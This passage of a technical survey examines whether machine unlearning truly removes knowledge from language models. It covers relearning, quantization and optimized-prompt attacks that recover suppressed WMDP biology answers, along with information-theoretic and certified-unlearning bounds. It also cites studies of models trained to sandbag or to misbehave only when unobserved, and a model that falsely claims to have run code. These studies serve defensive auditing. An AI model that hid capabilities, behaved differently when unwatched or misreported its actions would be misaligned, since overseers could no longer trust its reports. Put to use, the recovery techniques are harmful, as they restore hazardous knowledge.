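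Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. If so, good results on TOFU may overstate how well a method works on pretrained knowledge, because models also learn TOFU's fictitious authors in fine-tuning. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and the result is fragile. When an earlier version of the birthdays dataset accidentally gave some names more than one date, training on T did recover the information.

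They also checked that the test could detect concealment when they knew the model still had the facts. They taught a model birthdays while keeping the later half of its layers fixed, so the earlier half had to store the dates. Then they fixed the earlier half and ran gradient difference on the later half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, which pushed the model to hide particular people's dates instead of birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the retained birthdays was 82%. Training on T quickly brought accuracy back to 83%.

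A low score still does not prove removal. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring the facts in T might not restore those in V. The test also takes a lot of computation, because the auditor has to fine-tune the model repeatedly to find settings that work. It does not cover skills.

### Recovered accuracy in bits

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues ran experiments on all of WMDP's biology questions, without splitting them into T and V. They fine-tuned the RMU model on five examples from the forget set or ten from the retain set, which contains general biology papers but not the ones used to write the questions. They did not convert their accuracies into bits, so the table does this using the formulas for min-entropy leakage and Fano's inequality. It assumes that a reader without the model would be right 25% of the time.

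| Zephyr-7B | Accuracy | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Lower bound on Shannon leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 1.37 | 0.50 |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| After RMU, best single layer | 31.8% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| After RMU and ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| After RMU and five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 1.32 | 0.45 |

The two scales differ because min-entropy leakage depends on how many times more often the adversary guesses correctly. Raising the success rate from 25% to 29.9% multiplies it by 1.2, which corresponds to 0.26 bits of leakage. But an adversary who is right 29.9% of the time may still have nearly all of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, so the Shannon figure is close to zero. Fano's inequality assumes the least informative pattern of errors, in which every wrong option is equally likely, so the true Shannon leakage may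 be higher. It is at most the min-entropy figure if the adversary can do no better than accept the model's letter. After training on five examples, the letter therefore leaks between 0.45 and 1.32 bits.

The 25% prior is probably too low, because the wording of some questions may hint at the answer. If a reader could get 30% right without the model, the min-entropy leakage would be about zero after RMU, 1.06 bits after training on five examples and 1.10 bits before unlearning. The Shannon bounds would fall too, by an amount that depends on which questions the wording helps with. If it gave away one question in fifteen and revealed nothing about the rest, a reader would still score 30%, but the average uncertainty beforehand would be 1.87 bits instead of 2, and the bounds would fall to zero, 0.32 and 0.36 bits, in the same order. The min-entropy gap between the original model and the one trained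 on five examples stays at about 0.05 bits whatever the prior.

Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on NPO and ordinary refusal training. Training on ten retain-set examples raised accuracy from 29.5% to 52.7% after NPO and from 27.9% to 57.0% after refusal training. Accuracy with RMU reached 61.6%, so RMU gave less protection than refusal training. NPO gave the most protection, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

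### Training on one subject can bring back another

A model could in principle learn some biology from five biology examples, but not from cybersecurity examples. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material together, using a method related to RMU that adds a fixed direction to the activations for forget-set text. They tried a random direction and directions associated with truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, which was 63.9% before unlearning.

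| Direction added | After unlearning | After training on five cybersecurity examples | After cancelling the change in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 58.1% | 63.0% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 34.3% | 62.1% |
| Sentiment | 26.5% | 27.6% | 64.1% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 28.1% | 62.6% |

With the random direction, training on cybersecurity text brought back most of the biology knowledge, which is strong evidence that this knowledge was never removed from the weights. A plausible explanation is that the treatment made one change to both subjects, so training that reversed it for one also reversed it for the other. Training on biology had a weaker effect on cybersecurity, where five biology examples raised accuracy from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% before unlearning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text brought back neither subject.

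The other three models hardly responded to the cybersecurity examples. Dang and colleagues also estimated how unlearning had shifted the average activations and removed that shift while the model was running, without changing any weights. This restored almost all the biology knowledge in every model, so an auditor who used only the cybersecurity examples might wrongly conclude that the three models had lost it.

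None of these language-model experiments has a retrained model for comparison. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, does have one, because it uses image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. The classifiers were made to unlearn a set of unusual aeroplane pictures until accuracy on those pictures was about 50%, then trained further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. A retrained model stayed at 50% after the same further training, so the recovered accuracy must have come from the original training. When the forget set contained typical pictures, the unlearned models behaved much like the retrained one, presumably because a classifier can recognise a typical aeroplane from the other examples.

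### Why is unlearning easy to undo?

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the recovery by looking at the directions in which a model's activations change. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations for the forget set vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions, called dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the many others are called minor components.

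Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components. A simplified, linear model of training leads to a formula for the fraction of the change along component $k$ that $t$ steps of relearning undo:

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t}.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component, and $c$ is a positive constant. For example, if one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has undone 99% of the change along the first, it has undone only about 4.5% of the change along the second.

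This formula alone implies that enough training would eventually undo every change. But Xiao and colleagues also argue that the training signals from different examples tend to cancel out along minor components, so an attacker could not reliably undo the changes there even with much longer training.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation's direction and the dominant components before it computes the unlearning loss, which pushes more of the change into the minor components. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split, combining it with a base method that makes some of a model's internal outputs differ from the originals. They also tried an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant components from each weight update. The table gives accuracy on V after training on T, except in the first row.

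| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Base method | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| Base method with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| Base method with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| Base method with both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU alone made little difference. Adding MCU to CIR helped on all three datasets, with an MMLU score within about 1.5 points of the original model's. But WMDP-Deduped has only 785 questions, so a fifth of its cybersecurity questions is fewer than 157, and a difference of five or six points on so few questions could easily be chance.

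Xiao and colleagues also report how much accuracy rose during relearning. On cybersecurity, it rose 17.0 points with CIR alone and 5.7 points with both. About half of this difference comes from the model with both starting higher. It scored 25.9% before relearning, while the model with CIR alone scored 20.2%, which is below chance.

To check this explanation, they removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning was then 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone, so the benefit seems to depend on which directions MCU removes.

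Their explanation also raises a doubt about the test, because they describe minor components as holding information specific to individual examples. A method that changes those components might conceal each fact separately, in which case training on T may fail to restore the facts in V. Accuracy near chance on V could therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or that relearning restored only the facts in T.

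### Defences that anticipate relearning

Other developers train models to make relearning slower or less effective. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied one such defence to Zephyr-7B along with NPO, then fine-tuned the model on 60 examples from WMDP's biology forget set. Accuracy on the biology questions reached 63% with NPO alone but only 36% with the defence added. The difference is large, but 36% is still above chance, and the result doesn't show where accuracy would settle with more examples.

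*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a stage to existing unlearning methods and reports less recovery, even when the attacker can change all the weights. Recovery still rose as the attacker trained on a larger share of the material the model was meant to forget. PARS, which trains a model against probes, also reduced recovery on news articles.

A defence can also train the model against simulated attacks. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried this on a behaviour instead of a set of facts. The behaviour was agreeing with a user's false belief while knowing the truth. Without the defence, ten training steps on deceptive answers could restore most of it. The defended model withstood the ten-step attack that its training had simulated, but became worse at using legitimate information in its instructions. Siddiqui and colleagues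 tested an earlier defence based on simulated attacks in image classifiers, and it was no more resistant than the unlearning method it was built on. They found more resistance when unlearning had moved the weights further from the original model's.

A defence's success against an attack may depend on how the attacker trains the model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some unlearning methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, where each training step changes the weights less, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of rates. Similarly, after a more extensive search, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a model trained to resist fine-tuning as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports that its defence for an image generator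 works less well against Adam, a very common training algorithm, because the theory behind the defence assumes a simpler algorithm.

Auditors can make the opposite mistake and use an attack that is too weak. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), three of the five training algorithms tested were too ineffective to count as attacks. Some models seemed robust when the attacker had only retain-set data, but most of the forgotten content came back once the attacker also had forget-set data.

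Low recovery may also mean that unlearning has badly damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* attacked unlearned versions of four models, and 16 of these versions regained more than five points of accuracy. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost their general abilities regained at most 1.2 points, but this is not evidence that unlearning had removed the targeted knowledge. In another case, relearning raised a collapsed model's accuracy by partly repairing the model, so the gain is not evidence that unlearning had concealed the targeted knowledge in particular.

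### Recovery without training

Developers often compress a model to save memory, which can accidentally undo unlearning. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. If these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both numbers round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With this spacing, a change of 0.02 would disappear for about four weights in five.

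*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization brought knowledge back after every gradient-based method it tested, raising its measure of recovery by 0.06 to 0.07. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, note that compression weakens forgetting more than the model's general abilities. A developer who tests only the uncompressed model could therefore release a compressed version that still works well but has regained some of the suppressed knowledge.

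Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, can have a similar effect. *TRACE* (2026) pruned half the weights of a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned text with NPO. The model's perplexity on that text, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, fell from 16.07 to 5.07.

Recovering a suppressed fact by simply rounding the weights is especially clear evidence of concealment. Simple rounding uses only the weights, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the fact. If the fact comes back, the unlearned weights already contained it, and the attack did not teach it to the model.

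Several newer methods resist quantization. *Forgetting That Sticks* concentrates its changes in the part of the network it identifies with the unwanted knowledge. Putting a change of the same overall size into a hundredth of the weights makes each weight's change ten times larger, so it is more likely to survive rounding. With this method, quantization lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions by a further 0.04 instead of raising it. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found no recovery on MUSE's Harry Potter books, but on the news articles, quantization raised the score for factual knowledge by 9.43 points to 28.80. Larger changes can survive rounding without removing any knowledge, so these results rule out only one easy way to recover it.

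Some methods leave the original weights untouched. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) put all the unlearning into an adapter, a set of extra weights about 0.2% the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. They consider it a practical benefit that switching off the adapter restores the original model. If a developer released the adapter as a separate file, anyone who downloaded the model could also switch it off.

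## Does further training recover old knowledge or teach it again?

A model that translates French well with a French–English dictionary in its prompt may know no French. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain that a model has a capability only if some prompt can bring it out without supplying it. Relearning experiments raise the same problem. When an attack improves an unlearned model's score, either the weights still held the answers or the attack put them there. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published tests cannot distinguish these two cases, so the usual conclusion that unlearning fails is unproven.

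### Can a model improve on facts it never learned?

Feng and colleagues generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, whose training data therefore contained nothing about these people. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model answered the others significantly more accurately. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the questions. For example, an author's name may hint at a birthplace, or the correct options may share a style that the model learns to recognise.

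How much this result proves depends on how the questions were divided. The paper describes them as being about distinct people, but there are ten questions about each author. If the split was made question by question, about 92% of the questions left after training on 500 would concern an author who also appeared in the training questions. The improvement could then be ordinary learning, not a spurious correlation.

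With either kind of split, the baseline for an attack's score should be the score of a model that never knew the facts but has had the same training, rather than chance.

### How much can a prompt carry?

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and search for a string of tokens that, placed before a question, makes the model answer correctly. Łucki and colleagues did this to the RMU version of Zephyr-7B with a method called Enhanced GCG. A 100-token string raised the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%.

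Feng and colleagues suspect that such a string could contain the answers. The model answers 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions correctly, and they count 2 bits for each correct answer, or about 1,430 bits in all. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to 15 bits, and 100 tokens can carry up to about 1,500 bits.

The figure of 1,430 bits is too high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. A code that gave the answers to 40% of the questions and left the rest to guesswork would reach 55% with 0.8 bits per question. The most efficient code needs even less. Its cost is the same expression that appeared in Fano's inequality, here with an error rate of 0.45:

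$$2 - h(0.45) - 0.45\log_2 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits per question},$$

or about 380 bits for the whole test. The string has room for roughly four times that, so on capacity alone the objection is stronger than Feng and colleagues' own numbers suggest.

The string has room for the answers, but the optimisation would need a source for them. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. The answers to six four-choice questions contain at most 12 bits of information. If the questions are independent, those answers can't be used to work out the others, although they could contain evidence of a test-taking rule, such as that the longest option is usually right.

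Another possible source of the answers is the original model, which answers most of the questions correctly. As Feng and colleagues describe the search, it also rewards strings that bring the unlearned model's activations close to the original model's. The original model's activations on six questions are unlikely to convey the answers to more than a thousand others, and an auditor could rule out this source by running the search without the original model. If the score still rose by more than a test-taking rule could explain, the extra answers must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

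Feng and colleagues tried to show directly that a prompt can inject knowledge. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the biology test until it overfitted, then optimised a string on that copy using seven of the questions. When they put the string in front of the questions for the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The seven answers supply at most 14 bits, so most of the improvement has to come from somewhere else. It may come from the overfitted copy, which was trained on every answer. If so, the experiment shows that a string can carry answers from a model trained on them, which is a good reason to keep such models out of the search, but not that a search without one could do the same. The improvement may instead come from the ordinary model, which scored well above chance to begin with and may have more knowledge of biology than its answers normally reveal. The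 paper reports no comparison string that would separate these explanations. Researchers could get one by overfitting the copy on deliberately wrong answers. The ordinary model should then choose those wrong answers more often if the string carries answers, but not if it only brings out existing knowledge.

### When the format changes the result

Feng and colleagues also found that an attack's outcome depends on the form of the question. They took one model that had unlearned WMDP's biology material as multiple-choice questions, using NPO, and another that had unlearned it as ordinary text, using RMU. They then retrained each on retain-set material in both forms. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the form matched the one used in unlearning.

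The scoring method mattered even more. With the optimised string, the RMU model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap, especially for NPO. These attacks restored the original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four letters, but not when they compared those of the four answer texts.

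Feng and colleagues conclude from this that high letter scores may overstate what a model knows. That is right if "knows" means being able to explain the answer, but letter scores above a proper baseline still show a leak. A low score in one format is much weaker evidence that nothing leaks, because someone who downloads the model can try other formats.

The paper proposes that tests should add as little information as possible to the model and cover the different ways people will use it. To apply the first principle, the paper recommends giving attackers a declared "injection budget".

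They also suggest a measure in which the added information is visible, the adversarial compression ratio. This is the number of tokens in an answer divided by the number in the shortest added text that makes the model produce it. For the biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. For chemistry, which the RMU model had not been trained to unlearn, the median was 1.67 both before and after RMU.

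A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the model supplied part of a short answer, because tokens are a poor measure of the information in short answers. One freely chosen token can carry 15 bits, while identifying the right choice among four options takes only 2. The ratio is more convincing for a long passage, where the answer contains far more information than the prompt could.

### Models that lack the knowledge and models that hide it

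The most direct way to answer the objection is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger did this with invented birthdays, such a model reached at most 31.2% accuracy, so the attack's training could have taught very little. The model they had deliberately trained to conceal the birthdays returned to 83%. Relative to the 31.2% baseline, that is a leak of about 1.4 bits of min-entropy per date, though Deeb and Roger do not make this conversion themselves.

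The control does not cover the datasets where recovery was largest. Every large model has been trained on text about the events in the Years dataset, so no comparable model lacks that knowledge. Deeb and Roger chose facts so that knowing some shouldn't help anyone guess the others, but this is still an assumption for pretrained knowledge, and Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 is a reason to check it. An auditor could train a model on the dates of some events that happened after its training data ended, then test it on the dates of the rest. If the training doesn't help, the format of the questions probably doesn't reveal the answers.

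An auditor also needs the opposite control, a model known to have the knowledge but hide it. If an attack cannot recover the knowledge from that model, its failure on another model does not show that the other model lacks the knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by fine-tuning them to perform at full ability when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

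For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Recovering as much on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter does.

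Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, usually even when each area had its own password, although locking was less complete in that case. Training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective, which may help explain why some unlearned models did not regain the knowledge when trained on retain-set data alone.

Some attempts at unlocking failed or fell short:

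- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised performance above that model's own level but often left it far below what the password would unlock.
- Rewarding correct answers, without showing any, worked for code but did poorly on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.
- Small models trained from scratch with a password took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had the lock added afterwards.

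The last result suggests that ordinary password-locked models are an easy test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise warns that models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning may be harder to unlock. Unlearned models may be harder too, because unlearning is meant to damage the ability, while training on a password is not.

### Counting the bits that training adds

These controls show whether an attack works, but not how much it taught the model. For that, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Before the model trains on each example, record its loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. A label that the model already expects costs almost nothing, and a surprising one costs a lot. Add up these losses over the $n$ training examples, then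 subtract what $n$ new examples would cost the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on example $i$, which has question $x_i$ and label $y_i$. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

The sum is the number of bits Alice would have to send Bob for him to end up with her trained model, if both start with the same model and the same questions but only Alice has the labels. She sends each label in a code based on the model's current predictions, and both then train on it in the same way. Excess description length is the part of the sum that went into improving the model on new examples.

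Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits. The first has a concealed skill, and its loss falls to 0.7 bits after one example, 0.3 after two and 0.2 after three, where it stays. The second never had the skill, and its loss falls steadily, reaching 0.2 bits only after 80 examples.

| | Conceals the skill: 8 examples | Conceals the skill: 80 examples | Never had it: 8 examples | Never had it: 80 examples |
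|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses (bits) | 4.0 | 18.4 | 15.4 | 88.9 |
| Final test loss (bits) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| Excess description length (bits) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 72.9 |
| The same, per example | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Both models end with the same score, but one absorbed 2.4 bits and the other 72.9. Their per-example averages move in opposite directions. When training brings out an existing skill, the first few examples provide nearly all the useful information, so the average falls as more are added. When training teaches a skill, each example is of little use until the model has learned enough of the parts, so the average rises at first and falls only once the skill is complete. Donoway and colleagues treat the first pattern as the signature of elicitation and the second as the signature of teaching. The totals should not be compared after a fixed number of examples.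 After eight, the model being taught has the smaller total because it has hardly learned anything.

A few bits can improve thousands of answers because a model can apply one lesson, such as to stop avoiding the right option, to every question. Donoway and colleagues explain this with a learner choosing among $m$ possible rules, but they wrongly state that a label's mutual information with the rule can reach $\log_2 m$ bits even when the label's entropy is small. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either quantity. Suppose seven of eight equally likely rules predict "yes" and one predicts "no". A "no" identifies the rule and so supplies 3 bits, but it occurs only one time in eight, and the label supplies 0.54 bits on average. Six four-choice answers can therefore still supply at most 12 bits on average.

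The measure also depends on the training method, so a different learning rate can give a different total. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is never negative on average as long as training steps don't, on average, make the model worse at new examples. The total includes learning to present answers in the expected form, so they advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

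### Does the measure separate elicitation from teaching in real models?

*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applies the measure to several families of language models and to tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance.

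Donoway and colleagues summarise an experiment that is closer to a controlled test. Researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. Training on a later task then elicited existing knowledge instead of teaching it, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the excess description length fell almost to zero. The measure therefore depends on what the model already knows, not only on the amount of training.

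None of these experiments tested unlearned models. A model that has the whole skill and one that lacks it are the easy cases, but unlearning could leave a model in between, with some facts destroyed and others hidden.

Another way to limit what further training can teach is to restrict how many parameters it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

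The results from training the smaller numbers of parameters are hard to explain as teaching. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, enough for the answers to 100 four-choice questions. The estimate comes from whole models, so it is only a rough guide to what a few parameters can do, but even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters could hold no more than 3,200 bits. But 10,000 parameters at 2 bits each have room for all the answers in WMDP more than twice over, so the 95% figure does not by itself rule out teaching.

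In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this idea to audit models for hidden behaviours instead of knowledge. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody was reviewing the replies. One, for example, would then stop warning users about obvious dangers. Each model had a matching control that always behaved well. Ten attacks, which either used only prompts or supplied the opening of a reply, failed to distinguish the models from their controls.

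The researchers then fine-tuned each pair on open examples of the bad behaviour while letting only 5% of the parameters change. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour adopted it more strongly than its control. When too few parameters could change, neither model learned anything, and when too many could, the control caught up. A full fine-tuning attack can therefore hide the difference an auditor is looking for, because it can teach the control the behaviour too.

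They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, training produced this behaviour at 64% of the level that unrestricted training did. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. This comparison is less convincing because safety training discourages outbursts and drug recommendations especially strongly, so the 0% results may reflect that training rather than the absence of a hidden tendency. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

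### Comparing suppressed facts with new ones

None of these papers compares how many bits an unlearned model and a never-trained model need to reach the same score on suppressed knowledge. Deeb and Roger found that tests of relearning speed lack a baseline for how fast a model learns information that isn't in its weights, and this comparison would provide one. If the unlearned model needs far fewer bits than the never-trained model, its weights probably already contained the rest of the information.

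When the facts are independent, as birthdays are, the test questions have to cover the same facts as the training questions, in different words. Otherwise the never-trained model could never catch up, because learning some people's birthdays doesn't help it predict other people's. Its excess description length would stay near zero however long it trained, as it does with random labels.

Excess description length is also the wrong total to compare in this case. Donoway and colleagues give a formula for a model that has to see each of $K$ facts once, where knowing a fact saves $\Delta$ bits and the questions pick facts at random:

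$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\tfrac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

If a test covers 1,000 four-choice facts worth 2 bits each, a never-trained model will have met about 400 of them after 511 questions and, with guessing, will score 55%. It has learned 800 bits' worth of answers, but the formula gives only 187 bits because it subtracts the high loss on facts the model hasn't seen yet. The sum of the losses before the subtraction is 800 bits, which is the better measure of what the labels supplied. An unlearned model that reached 55% on the same test after labels had supplied only 20 bits would almost certainly have kept the facts.

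Unlearning can instead make the count too high. A never-trained model that guesses among four options has a loss of 2 bits on its first label, but an unlearned model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits. The unlearned model could then appear to need a lot of teaching when training is only correcting it. Averaging the model's probabilities equally with those of a random guess before computing each loss would limit the loss on any label to 3 bits.

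A large total might also mean that unlearning has damaged the model or made it resistant to training of any kind. To check, the auditor could teach the unlearned model newly invented facts of the same type and count the bits the same way. If the model learns the invented facts just as slowly, the large total is weak evidence about whether the suppressed facts were removed.

The invented facts would also be useful where no never-trained model exists. The auditor would compare suppressed facts with invented ones inside the same unlearned model, to see whether the suppressed ones return after far fewer bits. The two sets are hard to match, because real facts are often easier to guess than invented ones. A person's name, country and profession all narrow down a date of birth, for example, and a model could relearn real facts faster for that reason alone.

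## What would show that the knowledge is gone?

An attack that recovers suppressed facts without being given them proves that the weights held them. Proving that the facts are gone requires an upper bound on leakage, which failed attacks can't provide, however many there are. The bound has to come from how the developer made the model.

### What differential privacy guarantees about a fact

Suppose a fact has $K$ equally likely values. Training is partly random, so let $P(m\mid x)$ be the probability that it produces model $m$ when the true value is $x$. Suppose also that changing the fact changes the probability of any model by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Each of the other $K-1$ values would then have produced $m$ with probability at least $e^{-\varepsilon}P(m\mid x)$. Someone who has the model can therefore believe in $x$ with probability at most

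$$\frac{P(m\mid x)}{P(m\mid x)+(K-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon}P(m\mid x)}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}.$$

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, prove this limit in terms of min-entropy leakage, which is at most $\log_2$ of $K$ times the fraction above. For a four-choice fact, it gives:

| $\varepsilon$ | Best guess is right at most | Min-entropy leakage at most |
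|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.11 bits |
| 1 | 48% | 0.93 bits |
| 2 | 71% | 1.51 bits |
| 4 | 95% | 1.92 bits |
| 8 | 99.9% | 2.00 bits |

No lower limits would hold in general, because a system that reports the true value 47.5% of the time and each of the others 17.5% of the time reaches the limit for $\varepsilon=1$. By the data-processing inequality, the limits hold for every prompt, probe and fine-tuning attack, as long as the attacker's own data do not reveal the fact. They also bound the channel's min-capacity, so they hold for any prior and any non-negative gain function.

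Differential privacy often limits the effect of adding or removing one document. Changing a fact means removing one document and adding another, so the exponent can double. The image classifier that Steinke and colleagues audited had a proven $\varepsilon$ of at most 4. A guarantee that strong would still allow guesses among four choices to be right more than 98% of the time.

Repeating a fact across documents weakens the guarantee further. Alvim and colleagues note that if two databases differ in $d$ records, the factor grows to $e^{\varepsilon d}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ for a change to one document, the chance of a correct four-choice guess is at most 27% for a fact in one document, 48% for a fact in ten and 99.9% for a fact in eighty. The founding year of the World Health Organization must appear in thousands of documents. A developer could choose an $\varepsilon$ small enough to hide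 a fact that appears in 1,000 documents, but the guarantee applies equally to all documents, so the model would also learn very little of anything else that appears in only 1,000.

This is why the method suits one person's records better than widely published biology. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes DP2Unlearning, which combines differential privacy with later unlearning to get a formal guarantee for language models. According to the survey, the added noise makes models less useful, particularly those trained on large, varied text collections.

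### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning applies the same kind of guarantee to the removal step. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ the retrained one, both random because training is. An unlearning method is certified at $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in T]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures.

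Let $T$ be the set of models from which a given attack extracts the right answer. The attack succeeds on the unlearned model at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often as on the retrained model, plus $\delta$. The inequality also applies to failures, so the attack fails on the unlearned model at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times as often as on the retrained model, allowing for $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, an attack that gets 30% of answers right on the retrained model can get at most about 33% right on the unlearned one when $\varepsilon=0.1$, and at most about 74% when $\varepsilon=1$. If the retrained model's score is the prior, the min-entropy leakage is at most $1.44\,\varepsilon$ bits, again ignoring $\delta$. Relearning experiments try to make the same comparison, but the inequality covers all attacks at once.

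It is hard to prove that a method meets the condition. One early method, Certified Removal, estimates in a single step how the weights would differ without the forget set, and uses noise to hide the remaining error. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unseen Threat* that the main frameworks assume training has a unique best solution or settles into a unique distribution of solutions, which limits their use for complex models. Methods like Certified Removal also use the Hessian, a table of how each pair of weights jointly affects the loss. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

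Most methods also assume that the forget set is a random sample of the training data, according to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026). When it isn't, they add too much noise and badly damage the model. A forget set of only virology papers would be very far from a random sample.

A certificate also doesn't cover copies of a fact outside the forget set. If the developer lists 900 documents that give a date and misses 100, the retrained model will probably learn the date from the missed documents, and an unlearned model that outputs it can still satisfy the condition. An outsider cannot check a certificate by examining the finished weights, because the certificate describes the procedure that produced them. The outsider has to trust the developer's account of the training or find some way to verify it.

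### Does a certificate cover slightly altered inputs?

Hsu and colleagues argue that even a certified model can keep traces of what it forgot. They worked with image classifiers and added a little noise to forgotten images. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they define residual knowledge as

$$r_\tau=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

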